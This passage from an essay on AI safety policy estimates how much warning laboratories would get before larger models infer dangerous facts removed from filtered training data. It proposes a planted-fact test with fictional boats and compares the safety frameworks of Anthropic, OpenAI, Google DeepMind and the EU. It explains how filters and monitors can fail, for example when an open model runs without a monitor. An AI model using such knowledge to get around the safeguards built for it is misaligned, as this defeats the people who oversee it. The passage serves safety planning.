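| 81× (the 9× pace, doubled) | 2 months | 4 months | 1.6 years |

The first two ratios come from tests where the weaker models scored near chance. The third comes from OpenAI's coding forecast, where weaker models sometimes succeeded. Using the third ratio instead of the second lengthens the warning far more than any plausible slowdown in growth would. A laboratory would therefore gain more from detecting a model's first rare successes than from a better estimate of $g$.

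The last row shows what would happen if AI systems took over much of AI research. Anthropic counts a doubling of the rate of progress as two years' progress in one year. Ninefold annual growth would then become 81-fold, and every warning time would be halved.

Effective compute is only a rough guide to how well a model can infer what its training data does not state, because Anthropic planned to measure it on broad sets of tasks such as coding and science. A change in training, such as the easy-to-hard ordering that Yao and colleagues used, could improve this kind of inference much more than it improves performance on those tasks.

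### What uses up the months

The formula assumes that models grow smoothly, but laboratories train them in steps. At ninefold growth a year, a laboratory that trains a new flagship every six months takes threefold steps, which a fourfold forecast can cover. A laboratory that trains one flagship a year takes ninefold steps and would pass the end of the forecast in one run, so it would need to train an intermediate model first.

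Such models are expensive. To forecast four times ahead, a laboratory needs a model with a quarter of the final compute. If each smaller model in the series has a quarter of the compute of the next, the whole series costs

$$\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\dots \approx \tfrac13$$

of the final run. Earlier flagships could serve as part of the series, but only if the laboratory had trained them by the same method and with the same filter.

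A laboratory could also test a copy of the large model saved partway through training. A 100-day run at a steady pace uses a quarter of its compute by day 25, so a forecast that holds over a fourfold increase in compute would give 75 days' warning. That is enough time to stop the run, though the compute already used would be wasted. An unfinished model may also perform worse than a finished one trained with the same compute.

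The laboratory also needs time to respond. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish a full round of testing and decide what to do within about a month. If retraining took another three months, a warning of 7.6 months would leave about three and a half months to find the documents from which the model inferred the fact and build a better filter. That might be enough, but some alternative safeguards would take longer. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic guessed that protecting its most dangerous future models from theft by governments would take several years of planning.

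### A test with planted facts

A laboratory could invent several hundred fishing boats and assign each a home port at random from a list of 1,000 real ones. It would then write documents that contain evidence of each boat's port but never name it, and mix these documents into the pretraining data for a series of models of different sizes. A model trained on filtered data might likewise have evidence for a fact that its data doesn't state.

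Because the ports are chosen at random, any guess, even of a famous port, has about a one in a thousand chance of being correct. The ports should be real even though the boats are fictional. Models in Balesni and colleagues' experiments struggled most with chains of invented facts, so inventing the ports too might make the ability look weaker than it is.

The documents would vary in how directly they pointed to the port:

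- The easiest would mention a landmark that only one port on the list has, so a single clue would be enough.
- Others would give distances to known harbours, and the model would have to combine several.
- The hardest would give tide times with random errors, which identify the port only when the model pools many of them.

Each boat would have 10, 30, 100 or 300 clues. With 50 boats for each combination, the test would need 600 boats and about 66,000 documents. At 200 tokens per document, they would total about 13 million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of a 100-billion-token corpus. Another 50 boats would appear in documents without clues, to show how often the models succeed by guessing or because of a mistake in the design.

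Larger models usually train on more text, so the experimenters have to decide whether to increase the number of clues too. If the number stays fixed, the test measures $p(C)$ as defined earlier, with the evidence held constant. If it grows with the corpus, the test is closer to what happens when a developer collects more text and applies the same filter. Using separate boats for the two versions would show how much of any improvement comes from the additional clues.

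The researchers would ask the model for each boat's port in several wordings and allow no written reasoning. They would record how often the answer was correct, and the log-probability of the true port minus the average log-probability of the ports assigned to other boats in the same group.

They could then fit a curve such as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_d + b\,\log_{10} C + c\,\log_{10} n,$$

where $p$ is the success rate after subtracting guesses, $n$ is the number of clues, and $a_d$ is a constant for each level of directness. The ratio of $c$ to $b$ shows how far extra compute can make up for missing clues. Suppose $c$ is twice $b$, so that ten times as many clues help as much as a hundred times the compute. The results might look like this:

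| Clues per boat | Compute at which models name half the ports | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | $10^{21}$ | Measured |
| 100 | about $10^{22}$ | Measured |
| 30 | $10^{23}$ | Forecast |
| 10 | about $10^{24}$ | Forecast |

Small models with many clues would then help to predict what larger models can do with few clues, much as fine-tuned models did for Snell and colleagues. The forecast fails if compute matters more when clues are scarce than when they are plentiful, so the laboratory has to check it on a larger model left out of the fit. It should record the forecast before training that model, as OpenAI did with its coding forecast for GPT-4.

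The check would also show how much to trust the warning time. If such forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of two in compute, a fourfold lead could be anywhere from twofold to eightfold. If compute grows ninefold a year, that gives 4 to 11 months of warning.

Even if the forecast for the boats succeeds, the laboratory must still decide which boats a real filtered fact resembles. Nobody will know exactly how many clues about a dangerous procedure remain in a web corpus, or how direct they are. The laboratory could get a rough scale by removing some harmless real facts and seeing where they fall among the boats. The result would still be a range of dates, and the earliest is the one to plan for.

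### What could make the forecast wrong

Planted clues are more uniform than ordinary text. If every document about a boat follows the same few patterns, the model gets unusually consistent practice at one kind of inference, and the test may overestimate how well it would do on a real fact. But repetitive wording can also make a fact harder to use, as it did in the experiments with fictitious chatbots, so the test could also underestimate the model. The laboratory could have a language model write the clues into many kinds of document and add some false ones. But a real fact might be inferable in ways that none of the laboratory's experts had thought of, and the planted clues wouldn't cover those.

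Poor elicitation is more likely to make a filter look safer than it is. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, further training or repeated attempts. Tests without filler tokens, for example, understate how well some models chain facts. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its own past safety evaluations lacked basic techniques, including taking the best of several answers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. If someone later finds a technique that improves performance as much as four times the compute would, the laboratory loses its entire warning, even if nobody trains a larger model.

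A new architecture or training method can do the same, as GPT-6 Astra's jump ahead of the trend suggests. After such a change, the laboratory should retrain at least the smallest models in the series. If they need fewer clues than before, the old forecast no longer holds. This check takes little compute, but it would miss a method that helps only large models.

Filtering could fail sooner if models can reason in writing than if they must infer silently, since they chain facts far better when they can write out the steps. For a fact that follows from two others, models may therefore be able to reconstruct it in writing years before they can do so silently. The gap is probably smaller when the evidence is spread over hundreds of documents, because the model has to recall the clues before it can reason about them. A monitor might catch written reasoning, but a person who downloads an open model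 can run it without a monitor. The laboratory should ask about the boats both with and without written reasoning, and forecast a date for each.

### How much margin companies leave

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, included something close to a warning calculation. Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. It wanted the tests to trigger with a sixfold buffer before the models became dangerous. One way to achieve this was to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, so a model that succeeds 10% of the time would pass about 65% of the time.

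Suppose a model barely passes one round of tests as safe, and the next round comes after a fourfold increase. The remaining margin is then $6/4 = 1.5$, which lasts about two months at ninefold annual growth. If a round falls exactly at the trigger, the full sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months. The three-month rule would usually bring the next round forward, but a single large training run can pass through a fourfold increase in much less than three months.

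To set such a buffer, a company has to know what an ability looks like at a sixth of the compute at which it becomes dangerous. No one has forecast an ability that far ahead from chance-level scores. Anthropic later reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not predict it with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary. It is uncertain whether implicit inference improves smoothly.

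Anthropic has since loosened the schedule:

| Version | When Anthropic tests or reports | Required margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold buffer |
| 2025 | After a fourfold increase, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation | No fixed number; informal forecasts |
| July 2026 | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models | No fixed number |

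The forecasts in the 2025 version estimated how much test results would improve before the next round of testing, and Anthropic said that how to make them was an open research question. The 2026 version has no compute trigger. A warning sign that appeared just after one risk report might not be covered until the next, six months later, unless the company released a significantly more capable model in the meantime. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months, which uses up most of a fourfold lead.

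Anthropic has also changed what it must do after a warning. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In the current version, it commits to delays only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

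Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds in a margin by testing for something easier than the dangerous ability. Version 2 of its framework described early-warning evaluations with an "alert threshold", meant to flag when a model might be reaching a critical level. In the original version, the laboratory planned to pause development or deployment, or add further protocols such as more precise tests, if a model reached an evaluation threshold before protections were ready. Google DeepMind (2025) still describes early-warning tests as the core of its risk assessment, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a further set of capability levels to track.

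An alert gives useful warning only if some model scores between the alert threshold and the dangerous level. GPT-6 Astra would have been the first model to trigger an alert set at 20% on the five-step questions about Ulm, while the model before it would have triggered the same alert on the three-step version.

### Would any of these rules catch a failing filter?

Anthropic's current policy does not mention data filtering, although the company's researchers have tested it. Its planned protections against chemical and biological weapons are mainly classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls, and measures against theft. If Anthropic did rely on a filter, its commitments would require its risk reports to describe the filter and discuss how effective it is. That discussion would concern the models covered by the report, so it would not settle whether the same filter would work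 for the next model.

In its framework, OpenAI lists "training-data filtering to erase specific risk-enabling knowledge" among the safeguards that could stop users from getting dangerous help. It suggests checking such safeguards through attacks by testers, counts of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and public bounties for finding them. Testers could discover that a filter had already failed if they asked for the right fact, but none of these checks estimates how much larger a model could get before the filter failed.

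OpenAI also expects to reuse many safeguards from one deployment to the next, with little new stress-testing. This may be reasonable for a system that monitors users' requests, but it is risky for a filter, because the next model may infer more from the same text. Under the framework, forecasts can lead OpenAI to test a model during development, and the company starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. But the framework specifies no margin in compute or time.

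OpenAI's recent experience shows how late a warning can come. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after Astra came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI may have known more internally, but both assessments concerned a model that already existed. If filtering failed on such a model, a laboratory would have to retrain it or use other safeguards instead.

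The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security measures for the most advanced models. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached. OpenAI has published its own tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, including a set for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

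This duty could cover a failing filter indirectly. If a company relies on filtering to keep its models in a lower tier for biological risk, an honest estimate of when they will leave that tier has to account for when the filter will stop working. A company that extended the trend in its filtered models' test scores could formally meet the duty but miss the failure, because those scores may stay at chance until shortly before it happens. A planted-fact test would be a better basis for the estimate.

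The Commission is also considering combined industry-wide forecasts, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. These could improve estimates of how fast compute and efficiency are growing, which every warning time depends on. They would be much less useful for estimating the ratio $r$, because companies train on different text and filter it differently, so one company's filter could fail years before another's.
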